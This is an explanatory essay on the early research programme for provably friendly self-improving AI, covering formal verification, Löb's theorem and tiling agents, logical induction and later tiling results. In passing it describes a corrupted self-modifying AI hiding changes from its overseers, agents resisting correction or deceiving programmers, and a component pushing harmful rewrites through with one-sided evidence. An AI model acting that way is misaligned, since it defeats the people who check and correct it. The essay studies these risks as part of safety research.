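# The retreat from provably friendly AI and the early objections that it was infeasible

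## What "provably friendly" meant

According to Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, the American writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "Friendly AI" for an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would have a good effect on humanity. An AGI is a system able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that later made Friendly AI its main subject and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

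From about 2003 the institute argued that an AGI able to improve itself would be safe only if its makers had mathematically proved certain facts about it. Several people who were trying to build AGI replied that nobody could prove such facts about a real system. The institute later abandoned the programme, and most safety research turned to experiments on neural networks. How far the critics were right depends on which facts the institute hoped to prove, and the two sides often misunderstood each other on that point.

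The institute's interest in proof came from self-modification, an AI's rewriting of its own code or its design of a successor. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that almost any AI with goals would tend to modify itself, because it would benefit from an improvement over its whole future. But some changes would leave the system unable to meet its goals at all. Edge's profile *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* describes the aim as a theory of agents that "retain stable preferences while rewriting their source code". Yudkowsky had once been ready to build first and accept some risk. His essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) dates his change of mind to late 2002 and describes his new rule as not proceeding without positive knowledge that it is safe to do so.

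### The three parts of a safety proof

Formal verification means proving, by steps that a machine can check, that a program or design meets a precisely written requirement. Unlike a test, which tries only some inputs, a proof covers all of them. Engineers have verified complex hardware this way. In *Hardware Verification & Big Theorems*, Hunt describes the FM9801, a microprocessor model that Jun Sawada verified with ACL2, a program for building and checking proofs. The requirement was a description of the processor's instruction set, about 900 lines long, in which the machine executes exactly one instruction at every step. The design was 3,300 lines long and much more complicated, because it worked on several instructions at once and guessed which way the program would branch. Sawada proved that the two always compute the same results.

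A proof that something is safe combines a mathematical description of the system, a specification that states precisely what the system must or must not do, and a world-model that describes the environment assumed by any claim about the system's effects. It shows that a system matching the description, in a world matching the model, meets the specification. It gives no assurance if a chip has a manufacturing fault, the specification omits something people care about, or an event occurs that the world-model leaves out. The world-model for the FM9801 could be nearly empty because the claim concerned only what the processor computes, but a claim about what a machine does to people needs a much more detailed one.

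### Four theorems about one thermostat

"Provably friendly" could refer to any of four theorems, and the example of a thermostat is enough to distinguish them. Suppose the thermostat's computer switches the heater on when the sensor reads 19 degrees or less, switches it off at 21 or more, and otherwise leaves it as it is.

The correctness theorem is that the code meets its specification. If the sensor has 1,024 possible readings and the heater has two states, there are 2,048 cases, and a computer can quickly check them all. Bigger programs have too many cases to list and need real proofs, but the FM9801 is evidence that people can write such proofs for designs of several thousand lines.

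A thermostat that can rewrite itself might write and install a new version that warms the house before the family gets up. The goal-preservation theorem states that every later version keeps the goal of the first. The natural proof is by induction: the first version has the goal, and each version installs a successor only after proving that the successor has it too. But the property passed on must include this installation test, because otherwise the second version could follow the goal itself and still install a third that does not. This self-reference makes the theorem harder to prove than ordinary correctness. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a 2013 draft by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, addresses the problem for agents that approve the construction of similar agents with similar goals. The proof is much easier if the installer is hard-wired and no version can change it. Either way,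 the theorem does not show that the goal is the right one. If somebody typed 91 degrees instead of 19, the thermostat would preserve 91 through every rewrite.

The structure theorem is that the machine's internals have some stated property. Suppose a later version of the thermostat contains a simple model of how the house warms and cools, and picks the heater setting that the model predicts will bring the temperature closest to 20. An engineer could prove from the code alone that it picks settings this way. The theorem would remain true even if the model were badly wrong. If the sensor hung above a radiator, the thermostat would still pick settings this way while the bedrooms stayed cold. The counterpart for an AGI is a proof that the system picks the actions that score best on a given goal according to its own beliefs. How hard this is to prove depends on how the system is built. A proof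 can refer to a program's goal, model and search procedure if they are separate parts, but without such parts it may be difficult even to state the property.

Last comes the outcome theorem, that the machine's behaviour in the world is good for people. Even a modest piece of this, that the room stays between 19 and 21 degrees, needs some physics. Let T be the indoor temperature, T_out the outdoor temperature, h the rate at which the heater warms the room, k the rate at which heat leaks out, and u a number that is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. A simple world-model is

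dT/dt = h·u − k(T − T_out).

If the sensor is also exact and the heater responds at once, a room that starts inside the band stays there as long as the outdoor temperature is between 19 − h/k and 21. With h at 3 degrees per hour and k at 0.1 per hour, the guarantee covers outdoor temperatures from −11 to 21. If someone opens a window and k doubles, the lower limit rises to 4 degrees. On a frosty night the room then gets too cold, even though the proof contains no mistake.

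Keeping a room at 20 degrees does not guarantee a good outcome. Someone who is ill may need 24, and a faulty boiler can hold that temperature while filling the house with carbon monoxide. A full outcome theorem would need a mathematical statement of what is good for the people in the house, along with a world-model that includes boilers, windows and lungs. For an AGI, the specification would have to cover nearly everything people value, and the world-model nearly everything the machine could affect. Better theorem provers would not supply either, which is why the outcome theorem seems different in kind from the other three.

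### The lesson from cryptography

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, discussed the word "provably" in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* in October 2013. He compared it with "provably secure", which had long been both a research goal and a marketing term in cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could break a certain encryption scheme only if they could factor a number n, which mathematicians assume is impractical when n is large enough. They have not proved this assumption, so Rabin's result is conditional on it.

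Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA encryption, soon pointed out a worse problem. Rabin's scheme became much easier to break if an attacker could trick its user into decrypting a text of the attacker's choosing. The scheme encrypts a message by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by n, so decrypting means finding a square root. A real n would have hundreds of digits, but the attack also works with n = 77. The attacker picks 10, squares it, gets the remainder 23, and persuades the user to decrypt 23, which has four square roots: 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the user's machine returns 45, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35, and the largest number dividing both 35 and 77 is 7. The attacker has now factored n and can read all the user's encrypted messages. An answer of 32 works just as well, and after 10 or 67 the attacker tries again.

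This is the same calculation that proves the theorem. Rabin argued that any device able to decrypt can be turned into one that factors, and in Rivest's attack the user's own computer serves as that device. The theorem was still true, but its formal requirements did not include an attacker who can ask for decryptions.

Muehlhauser gave similar examples. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked an early version of RSA using the error messages returned after failed attempts. Other attackers have measured a computer's power consumption or the radiation it gives off, neither of which appears in the usual mathematical description of a cipher. Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. Boldyreva and colleagues published a "provably secure" signature scheme in 2007, and two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that it was easy to break. The four-page proof contained an error that nobody had caught.

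Muehlhauser drew from this two reasons why no system is provably secure, or provably friendly, in the strongest sense. People can never be completely certain that the formal specification captures everything they care about, or that the proof is free of mistakes. Wei Dai, a programmer known for work in cryptography, had already expressed both fears about a supposedly safe AI design, in a comment that the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky quoted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1*.

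The two reasons don't seem equally serious. Engineers know how to make a faulty proof less likely. *A Verified Lisp Implementation for A Verified Theorem Prover* (Myreen and Davis, 2016) presents a theorem prover that has itself been verified by a machine-checked proof, down to the programming language it runs on. Davis had built the prover as a series of eleven proof checkers. The first was simple enough for people to check by reading, and he proved each later one faithful to it. No similar method exists for specifications, because no machine can compare a formal statement with what people meant by it. Muehlhauser thought friendliness was the hardest case because specifying it involves a lot of philosophy, which humans are notoriously bad at.

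Muehlhauser does not include the world-model in his two reasons, although the power-consumption attacks are a good example of a world-model failing. The omission matters fairly little for a proof about what happens inside a computer, since the relevant world is a chip, but it would be a large gap for the outcome theorem.

Muehlhauser still wanted proofs, to complement testing and give people more confidence than they could otherwise have. The post summarized the institute's message as being that a Friendly AI with a proof of correctness "might work" and one without "definitely won't work". The institute did not expect to verify a whole AGI. Muehlhauser mentioned the possibility of an agent built in layers, with only the top control layer designed to allow formal proof.

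### What Yudkowsky had promised

In a note to the post, Muehlhauser wrote that the institute's staff tried to avoid phrases like "provably Friendly" because people often took them for a complete guarantee. Critics often accused Yudkowsky of advocating "provably friendly" AGI, but Muehlhauser could not find a case of Yudkowsky using the words. He guessed that if Yudkowsky had used them, he meant proofs about the AGI's internal structure, not about its behaviour in the physical world. A reader then sent several passages that came close to the phrase, and Muehlhauser added them in October 2014.

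The clearest explanation is from a mailing list in September 2005. Yudkowsky compared an AI's rewrites of itself to processor designs. No known algorithm could prove such a design correct unaided in the age of the universe, but the proof becomes manageable when people choose the intermediate steps and a machine verifies them. Yudkowsky did not claim that this gives certainty, because the axioms might be inconsistent. Proof appealed to Yudkowsky because, if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, so errors do not accumulate over many rewrites. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI at least as good at deduction as a human mathematician could make "provably correct rewrites". This is the goal-preservation theorem, modelled on the correctness theorem.

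Two passages from October 2008 give much less detail. One is just the phrase "provably correct Friendly AI", which Yudkowsky did not explain and which could mean any of the four theorems. The other refers to a Friendly AI that "(provably correctly) self-improves", which again means goal preservation.

The fourth passage is from Yudkowsky's essay *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* (3 December 2008), which sets out several ways that AI might develop. In one of them, programmers with deep insight into intelligence build a mind capable of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications". Yudkowsky could see no other way to aim precisely enough to get a Friendly AI. Taken alone, the word "noncatastrophic" suggests the outcome theorem, because catastrophes happen in the world. But later that month, Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* described a guarantee that would survive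 a billion self-modifications, and stated that it applied to the AI's internal criterion for choosing actions "rather than external consequences".

In *Chinese Parent Theorem* (March 2010), Ben Goertzel, an AGI developer and one of the institute's main critics, quoted an even plainer statement from Yudkowsky. It said that the proof would concern only the AI's cognitive processes, inside the highly deterministic environment of a processor, and not "a physically good outcome". The proof would establish something like "this AI will try to maximize this goal function given its beliefs", and that this whole property would be preserved when the AI modified itself. Goertzel is the source for this wording, but it agrees closely with what Yudkowsky had published in 2008.

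So these passages promise the goal-preservation theorem and the structure theorem, with the correctness theorem as a tool for proving them. None of them promises the outcome theorem, and the most detailed ones explicitly disclaim it.

People understandably took "provably friendly" to mean a proof about behaviour in the world, since that is its literal meaning under the definition in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). That paper defined "Friendly" as a set of external behaviours that a human would roughly call friendly, and expressly not as any particular internal design. One commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* asked for a formal definition of "Friendly" as the least that would make the project worth taking seriously. Goertzel also complained that nobody had defined "provably", and his summary of the institute's position in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010)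 used the phrase "provably Friendly architecture".

Theorems about a machine's internals do not settle how to give it a good goal. The institute knew this, and its later research agenda, by Soares and Fallenstein, has one chapter on highly reliable agents, including world-models and reasoning about successors, and a separate chapter on specifying values. Goertzel had divided the problem in much the same way. He called a system "steadfast" if it keeps its goals over a long period, and treated encoding a beneficial goal as a separate task.

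Goertzel thought steadfastness might be the easy half of the problem. *Chinese Parent Theorem* proposed putting a fixed goal evaluator outside the system to score possible futures, like a parent who keeps reminding a child of its original aims. The system's goal would include preserving this arrangement. Goertzel conjectured, without completing a proof, that such a system would keep its architecture while it improved itself, assuming that the evaluator did its job correctly and that nobody tampered with the hardware. Goertzel thought the really hard problem was satisfying the first assumption, which required an evaluator that could update the goals as the world changed and still keep to their spirit.

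## The institute's case for proof and the mathematics it produced

The institute wanted proofs because small risks add up. An AI that rewrites itself may damage its own goal by mistake, and if every rewrite carries a separate risk of this, a long enough series will almost certainly go wrong. The institute's researchers tried to describe an AI that could avoid the problem by proving each change safe before making it. They soon ran into a theorem of logic that seems to rule this out, and spent years looking for ways around it.

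### Small risks over many rewrites

Let p be the chance that one rewrite corrupts the goal. If rewrites fail independently, the chance that the goal survives n of them is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small.

| Chance of corruption per rewrite | 1,000 rewrites | 1 million rewrites | 1 billion rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 37% |
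| 1 in a trillion | over 99.9999% | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala suggested that the institute also consider rougher safety measures. Yudkowsky replied that the point of Friendly AI had always been to avoid a separate chance of failure at each rewrite, not to achieve perfect safety. Over a billion rewrites, he argued, any such chance adds up to nearly 1. He thought that people content with a method that seemed 40% likely to work would never examine it closely enough to discover that its real chance was about zero. "Any such chance" is an overstatement, since one in a trillion would be fine. But to keep a 99% chance of survival over a billion rewrites, the chance of failure at each one could be no more than about one in a hundred billion, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that by ordinary means.

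Proof keeps the risk of failure from growing with each rewrite. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something is wrong with the whole proof system, such as an inconsistency in its axioms, and that otherwise every proof it accepts is sound. The chance of survival is then at least 99%, whether the AI rewrites itself once or a billion times, because every rewrite relies on the same proof system. This is why it mattered to Yudkowsky in 2005 that a valid proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten.

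Yudkowsky's comparison with processor designs answered the worry that nobody could find such proofs. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible pairs of inputs, and a computer that checked a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years. An engineer instead chooses a lemma, an intermediate statement that makes the rest of the proof easy. For long multiplication, a good lemma is that after k steps the running total equals the first number times the last k digits of the second. The computer then only has to check that one more step keeps this true. An AI would need to find such lemmas for changes to its own design. In the 2005 message, which MIRI later quoted, Yudkowsky granted that this might be "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building an AGI, but pointed out that the plan was to build one.

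*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's June 2013 post announcing the institute's main paper on the subject, argued that statistical testing is a poor way to rule out a rare catastrophe because it measures average performance on a set of problems. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a rewrite of the AI fails less than once in a hundred billion cases, an engineer would need about 300 billion tests without a failure, and the next rewrite would need the same number again. The post limited the claim to certain rewrites, such as those that could affect how the AI represents or interprets its goals, and to some stages of the AI's development. The argument also relied on these changes happening inside a computer chip, where events are very predictable.

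### What the argument assumes

The arithmetic is right, but it implies near-certain failure only if the AI makes a great many risky rewrites, nobody corrects a mistake in time, and the mistakes are independent.

An AI that makes only a thousand risky rewrites, each with a one-in-a-million chance of changing its goal, has a 99.9% chance of keeping that goal. Most improvements to a program's speed or memory use need not change its goal. An AI that understood how the risks add up might make few of the dangerous rewrites, although it could then fall behind a more reckless rival.

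The institute doubted that anybody could correct mistakes because it expected a hard takeoff, a very fast rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a slower rise, people could test each version and restore an earlier one if necessary. If they caught and reversed 99.999% of corruptions, a one-in-a-million risk per rewrite would fall to one in a hundred billion, low enough for a billion rewrites. Catching that many would be hard, particularly if a corrupted system tried to hide the change. With only a thousand rewrites, though, the AI would probably be fine even if they missed every corruption.

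Independence is probably the weakest of these assumptions, because software mistakes often have a common cause. If there is a 1% chance that the AI's method of checking its changes has a serious flaw, and otherwise the method works every time, the goal has a 99% chance of surviving even without any proofs. The risk might also fall as the AI gets better at checking. If it is 1% for the first rewrite and halves with each one after that, the goal has about a 98% chance of surviving an endless series of rewrites.

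The argument shows that a self-improving AI needs some way to keep its total risk from growing, and proof is one candidate. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2013 post suggested another, which is to keep the goal in a part of the program that no version can change. The thinking algorithm and the decision algorithm, which contains the goal, would be fixed, while a database of beliefs could change. But the commenter also noticed that a goal only makes sense in terms of certain beliefs. If the AI's idea of a "person" shifts, a goal about people shifts too, even though nobody has edited it.

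Proof does not remove every independent risk either. A stray particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory regardless of what has been proved about the code. Error-correcting hardware makes this much rarer, but the argument depends on a deterministic environment, and a chip is only approximately deterministic.

Some people who accepted the institute's reasoning considered a fallback. In 2006 Michael Wilson, an AI developer, wrote on an AGI mailing list that if nobody could make a fully formal approach work, researchers might have to settle for "some form of probabilistic verification". Wilson's hybrid would prove some constraints directly to limit what the AI could do, then calculate that it would very probably stay friendly within those limits, perhaps using experiments. Wilson thought this much better than purely informal methods but saw two main weaknesses. Any uncertainty that grew each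 time the AI rewrote itself would soon make the calculation useless during a takeoff, and people tend to make serious mistakes about probability. Wilson also warned that a careless combination could be worse than an informal design alone, because the formal system's power to make sweeping changes might override whatever protection the informal part provided.

A designer can stop statistical risk from compounding. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces each proof with a statistical certificate of improvement and limits the total risk of error over the whole run. For example, a designer could allow the kth change a risk of 1% divided by k(k + 1). The total would never exceed 1%, however many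 changes there were, though the thousandth change would be allowed a risk of only about one in a hundred million.

This addresses the arithmetic without proofs, but the certificate covers a narrower property, improvement on a chosen evaluation. A rewrite could raise the average score and still corrupt the goal in rare situations that the evaluation misses, which is the sort of failure Yudkowsky worried about. Wilson's two-part scheme therefore looks sensible, since it uses proofs for the few changes that could be catastrophic and statistics for the rest.

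### Why an agent cannot trust its own proofs

An AI that approves its successors by proof has to prove that their reasoning is reliable, which is difficult even when the successor is an exact copy. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. "Tiling" refers to an agent approving a successor like itself, which approves another, and so on.

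The obstacle comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a consistent system of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and write □φ for the claim that T proves the statement φ. Anyone who relies on T presumably accepts □φ → φ, which means that if T proves φ, then φ is true. Löb's theorem is that T proves □φ → φ only if it also proves φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) observes that, as a consequence, a proof system cannot trust itself except when it already knows the answer.

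The proof is short and starts from the assumption that T contains a proof of □φ → φ. It uses a sentence ψ that amounts to "if T contains a proof of this sentence, then φ". The logician Kurt Gödel had shown how to write such self-referential sentences in arithmetic.

1. Suppose that T contains a proof of ψ. T can check proofs, so it also contains a proof that ψ has a proof. Put these together with what ψ means, and T contains a proof of φ. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside T, so T contains a proof of □ψ → □φ.
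2. Combining this with the assumption □φ → φ gives a proof of □ψ → φ.
3. But □ψ → φ is just what ψ means, so T now contains a proof of ψ.
4. T can therefore prove □ψ, and step 2 then gives φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a consistent T cannot prove that it never proves 0 = 1. This is Gödel's result that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

A toy problem from the post *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem* illustrates how this affects an AI. An agent has to answer a hard mathematical question and design a successor, which does the same with another question, and so on for a fixed number of rounds. The questions get harder, so the first agent cannot answer them all in advance. The final reward is the number of correct answers.

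Suppose that agent A reasons in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and wants to build agent B, which asserts a statement only after finding a proof of it in Peano arithmetic. A can read B's code and prove that if B asserts φ, then φ has a proof. To show that B's assertions are true, A must also prove □φ → φ, which means that if φ has a proof, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, A can prove this only for statements that it can already prove. But A does not know which statements B will assert, and it is building B to settle questions that A lacks the time or ability to settle. If A insists on a proof that B's answers will be right, it can never approve B.

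The 2013 draft describes the same difficulty for actions instead of answers. A and B each act only after proving that the action will achieve the goal. A can show that B will have such a proof for any action it takes, but A cannot conclude from this that the action will achieve the goal. The draft required a solution to work without A predicting exactly what B will do. The institute called this requirement the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had pointed out that writers cannot say what a character much smarter than themselves would do.

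None of this gives people a reason to distrust B. Mathematicians generally believe the theorems of Peano arithmetic are true, so they can conclude that B will give correct answers. Engineers can hard-wire a proof checker they trust and let it approve rewrites without asking the AI to endorse the checker. Löb's theorem becomes a problem when the AI has to judge whether to keep its present way of reasoning, for example when deciding whether to replace the checker with a better one.

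### Partial ways around the obstacle

One way around it is to give A an extra axiom. Call Peano arithmetic T₀, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that everything provable in T₀ is true. Let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. After ten generations the agents reach T₀ and have to stop. A designer could start at the billionth level, so this limit may not matter much in practice. It is more troubling that every successor reasons in a weaker system than its parent, because the goal was self-improvement.

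According to its abstract, the 2013 draft presents technical methods that avoid the obstacle but only partly address the underlying puzzles. Later work described agents that can tile if they can prove some basic "nice properties" of their environment. Nate Soares, then a researcher at the institute, extended that work in *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (2014). He showed that one such environment is a causal graph (a diagram of which events influence which others) with a particular structure.

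People outside the institute also worked on the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) uses systems that reason about which statements an agent may assert, rather than which are provable. These systems can handle cases where one agent relies on a second agent's reasoning, as long as only the first agent acts. For a self-modifying AI, this restriction could mean forbidding it to rewrite certain parts of its code. According to the paper, the problem is much harder if the second agent may also act.

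*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the difficulty extends to logics of knowledge and belief. Several standard logics of knowledge include the rule that whatever an agent knows is true. The rule is harmless until the agent can form sentences about its own knowledge. Löb's theorem then makes every statement provable, including contradictions. Logics of belief have a similar problem. The paper proposes two replacement logics in which the proof of Löb's theorem fails.

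In 2025 James Payor described a simpler approach in the post *Working through a small tiling result*. The agent proves that a safety proof for a future program will exist when it is needed, rather than proving that the program will be safe. A could do this in the toy problem, because B's code shows that B never asserts anything without a proof. The agent then never has to infer that a statement is true because it is provable. The people who run the agent do have to make that inference, but Löb's theorem does not prevent them from trusting the system from outside. Payor wrote that the idea was not new and that the result would be brittle.

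These results reduce the obstacle a good deal for agents that reason purely by logic, but the 2013 draft left open a different problem for uncertain agents. A valid proof remains valid whatever the agent learns later, so one part of a program can suggest changes by any method while another part accepts those that come with a proof. But a good argument that a change has a 99% chance of helping may become a bad one when the agent learns another fact. A suggester could therefore win approval for a harmful change by presenting true but one-sided evidence. As Yudkowsky explained in the comments on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the separation between suggester and verifier fails for agents that maximize expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of an action's possible results.

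The draft also left open what an agent with limited time should prove. Such an agent cannot prove that a rewrite is the best possible, because it cannot examine every alternative. If it accepts any rewrite that is good enough, it may accept one far worse than it could have found. Yudkowsky thought the Gödel machine's rule for accepting a rewrite was underspecified.

In the same comments, one reader objected that there were so many possible models of a self-improving AI that work on any single one would almost certainly prove irrelevant, like trying to make AI safe by modelling it as the Chinese economy. Yudkowsky agreed that the paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work, and that solving Löb's problem might not bring anyone closer to building a Friendly AI. But he argued that anyone who could not describe perfect chess with unlimited computing power would be too confused about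 the game to build a practical chess program. He hoped for similar clarity about self-improving AI, and would have considered it significant progress to list five key properties that the tiling design lacked. This seems a reasonable defence of basic research, but it is much weaker than the argument about a billion rewrites. That argument implies that builders need something like a proof, but not that logical agents are the right place to look for it.

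### The 2014 agenda

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) made tiling part of a larger research programme. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify good goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent cooperates while its programmers fix their inevitable mistakes. They chose problems that people could start on immediately, that few others were studying, and that would be unsafe to leave to an AI. They considered formal verification of programs "absolutely crucial" for very reliable software, but left it out because many researchers were already working on it.

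The agenda covers six topics:

- realistic world-models, for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about
- decision theory, the study of what an ideal agent would choose
- logical uncertainty, or how to reason about mathematical facts before working them out
- Vingean reflection, or how to reason about agents cleverer than oneself, which includes tiling
- error-tolerant designs that do not give an agent reasons to deceive its programmers or resist correction
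- value specification, or how an agent could learn what to value

The problem with world-models starts from a method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. His ideal predictor considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and gives more weight to simpler ones. It sits outside the world and receives data through a single channel, whereas a real AI runs on a machine that is part of the world and that it can alter or damage. Soares and Fallenstein asked what the corresponding ideal would be for such an agent, a problem they called naturalized induction, but had no answer.

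They had no answer either to ontology identification, the problem of finding, in the AI's own model of the world, the things its goal refers to. Their example is an AI whose goal is to make diamond, defined by its arrangement of atoms. If the AI comes to model the world with quantum physics, its model may not contain atoms as basic objects, and something has to determine which of its quantum states count as diamond. The goal-preservation theorem is of little use here, because an AI could keep the definition unchanged while losing track of what it refers to.

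Soares and Fallenstein promised less in the agenda than the earlier talk of provably correct rewrites had. They wanted a "formal understanding" of why a system should work, which meant knowing exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and why a practical design would solve it. They thought the design question had to wait until somebody had a practical design. To argue against relying on tests, they cited a 2002 case in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, to make an oscillator. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a radio and picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. An engineer who simulated only the parts of the circuit that seemed relevant would never have seen this solution. But a proof about the simulated circuit would have missed it too, so the example supports the case for better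 world-models more than the case for proof.

### Logical induction

The agenda's best-known result is about logical uncertainty. For example, the digit of π in position 10^50 is not random, but someone who cannot calculate it ought to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that it is a 7. Ordinary probability theory cannot be used here, because it assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of their beliefs.

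In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at the institute presented an algorithm that assigns probabilities to all statements in a formal language and improves them over time. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, explain the algorithm as a stock market. Each statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the share's price is the statement's probability. An algorithm is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and limits its possible losses can make unlimited profits by trading at the algorithm's prices. Polynomial time means the strategy's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days of trading.

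Suppose the market priced every claim of the form "this distant digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents. A trader could sell a share in each one. About a tenth of the claims would turn out to be true, so the trader would take in 50 cents per share and pay out 10 cents on average, and could repeat this forever. A logical inductor cannot be exploited this way, so its prices must settle near 10 cents. If a simple pattern did predict the digits, some other trader would exploit it, and the prices would have to follow the pattern, often long before anyone could calculate the digits.

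A market that paid only when somebody found a proof would estimate whether statements are provable rather than whether they are true. A statement that nobody can prove or disprove would be worth nothing, and so would its negation. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains how logical induction avoids this. It values a trader's shares in every world that is consistent with what has been proved so far, using only the rules for "and", "or" and "not" to check consistency, so the prices of a statement and its negation keep adding up to $1.

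The criterion also handles some self-referential statements, such as "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". A share in this statement is worth $1 if the price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. A logical inductor's prices for a series of such statements approach 50 cents so closely that traders cannot reliably exploit the difference. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that logical inductors come to trust their own reasoning, in the sense that their current probabilities take proper account of their expected future probabilities. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the algorithm never has to assume that it is always right.

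The algorithm in *Logical Induction* needs an enormous amount of computation. *Logical Induction* calls it "computable", which means only that a computer would eventually finish each day's work. On day n, the algorithm considers the first n trading strategies on a list of all of them and has to find prices that their combined trades cannot exploit. There are about 10^30 programs that are 100 bits long, the length of only about a dozen letters of text, so the algorithm may not consider a particular strategy of even this length until around day 10^30. The guarantees describe the long run and put almost no limit on how bad the prices can be on any given day. The paper defines good reasoning and proves that something can satisfy the definition, but no one could use the algorithm to run an AI.

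### Tiling after 2018

In 2018 Soares, by then the institute's executive director, wrote in a research update that he had "stumbled across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem" while working on something else. In a footnote he promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and added that he was not putting much time into writing papers (Nate Soares, 2018). The paper does not seem to have appeared. Without it, nobody outside the institute can judge the solution or tell which version of the problem it solves.

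Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) describe earlier work on tiling in *Understanding Trust* but mention no such solution. They note that the logical approach "faced serious obstacles" and turn to agents that maximize expected utility. In their terms, an agent trusts its later self if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that self.

A well-known puzzle shows that ordinary decision theories fail this test. A predictor who can perfectly foresee the agent's choices tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth half of $100 minus half of $10, or $45. After the coin lands heads, paying just loses $10, so an ordinary agent refuses. If it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would become an agent that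 pays. The programmer Wei Dai's updateless decision theory avoids this inconsistency by choosing the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

Demski and colleagues prove several tiling theorems for updateless agents. The simplest is about an agent that chooses its response to every possible situation in a single calculation. For each plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without it. If the world rewards only outward behaviour, the two plans are equally good, so the agent has no reason to prefer modifying itself. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything at the start and never has to trust a later self whose choices it cannot foresee.

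Demski and colleagues' most interesting theorem is about an agent that makes one decision at a time and knows the rule it will use for later decisions, but not what it will decide. Under some strong assumptions, this agent also never prefers to modify itself. The theorem assumes that each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one situation and cannot lead to further modifications. It also assumes that, before the agent knows what it will choose later, it either knows exactly how valuable that choice will be or overestimates its value. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have picked it. They describe their results as sketches and expect even the next round of theorems to be "woefully unrealistic".

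The theorem also doesn't rule out every self-modification, because an agent that never strictly prefers to modify itself may still be indifferent and might make the change anyway. That would be acceptable if the change affected nothing people care about. But indifference here means only that the agent's own expected utility is the same either way, so the theorem offers no protection when that utility leaves out something people care about.

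Logical induction does not yet fill the gaps. An updateless agent acts on what it would have wanted at the beginning, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done little computation by then. Demski and colleagues conjecture extra conditions that might make logical induction compatible with updatelessness.

Two papers from 2026 study the limits of verifying self-modification. *The Self-Improvement Problem* examines systems that verify a change before making it, using programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* proves that for broad classes of self-modifying programs, no general procedure can always determine whether a property will survive the next modification. Adding an equally general AI as supervisor does not help, because the supervisor must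 also be verified, and so on without end.

These theorems rule out a procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but the institute's plan does not need one. Yudkowsky's AI could install the changes it had proved safe and reject everything else. It would turn down some changes that are in fact safe, and how much it would lose by this depends on how many useful improvements have proofs that it can find. The theorems don't show how many there are.

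Meanwhile, engineers have built self-improving systems without waiting for an answer. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several that use the results of running code where proofs are unavailable. They include STOP, which improves a procedure for optimizing programs, and Gödel Agent, in which a language model rewrites the agent's own logic. Gödel Agent is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but does not require proofs.

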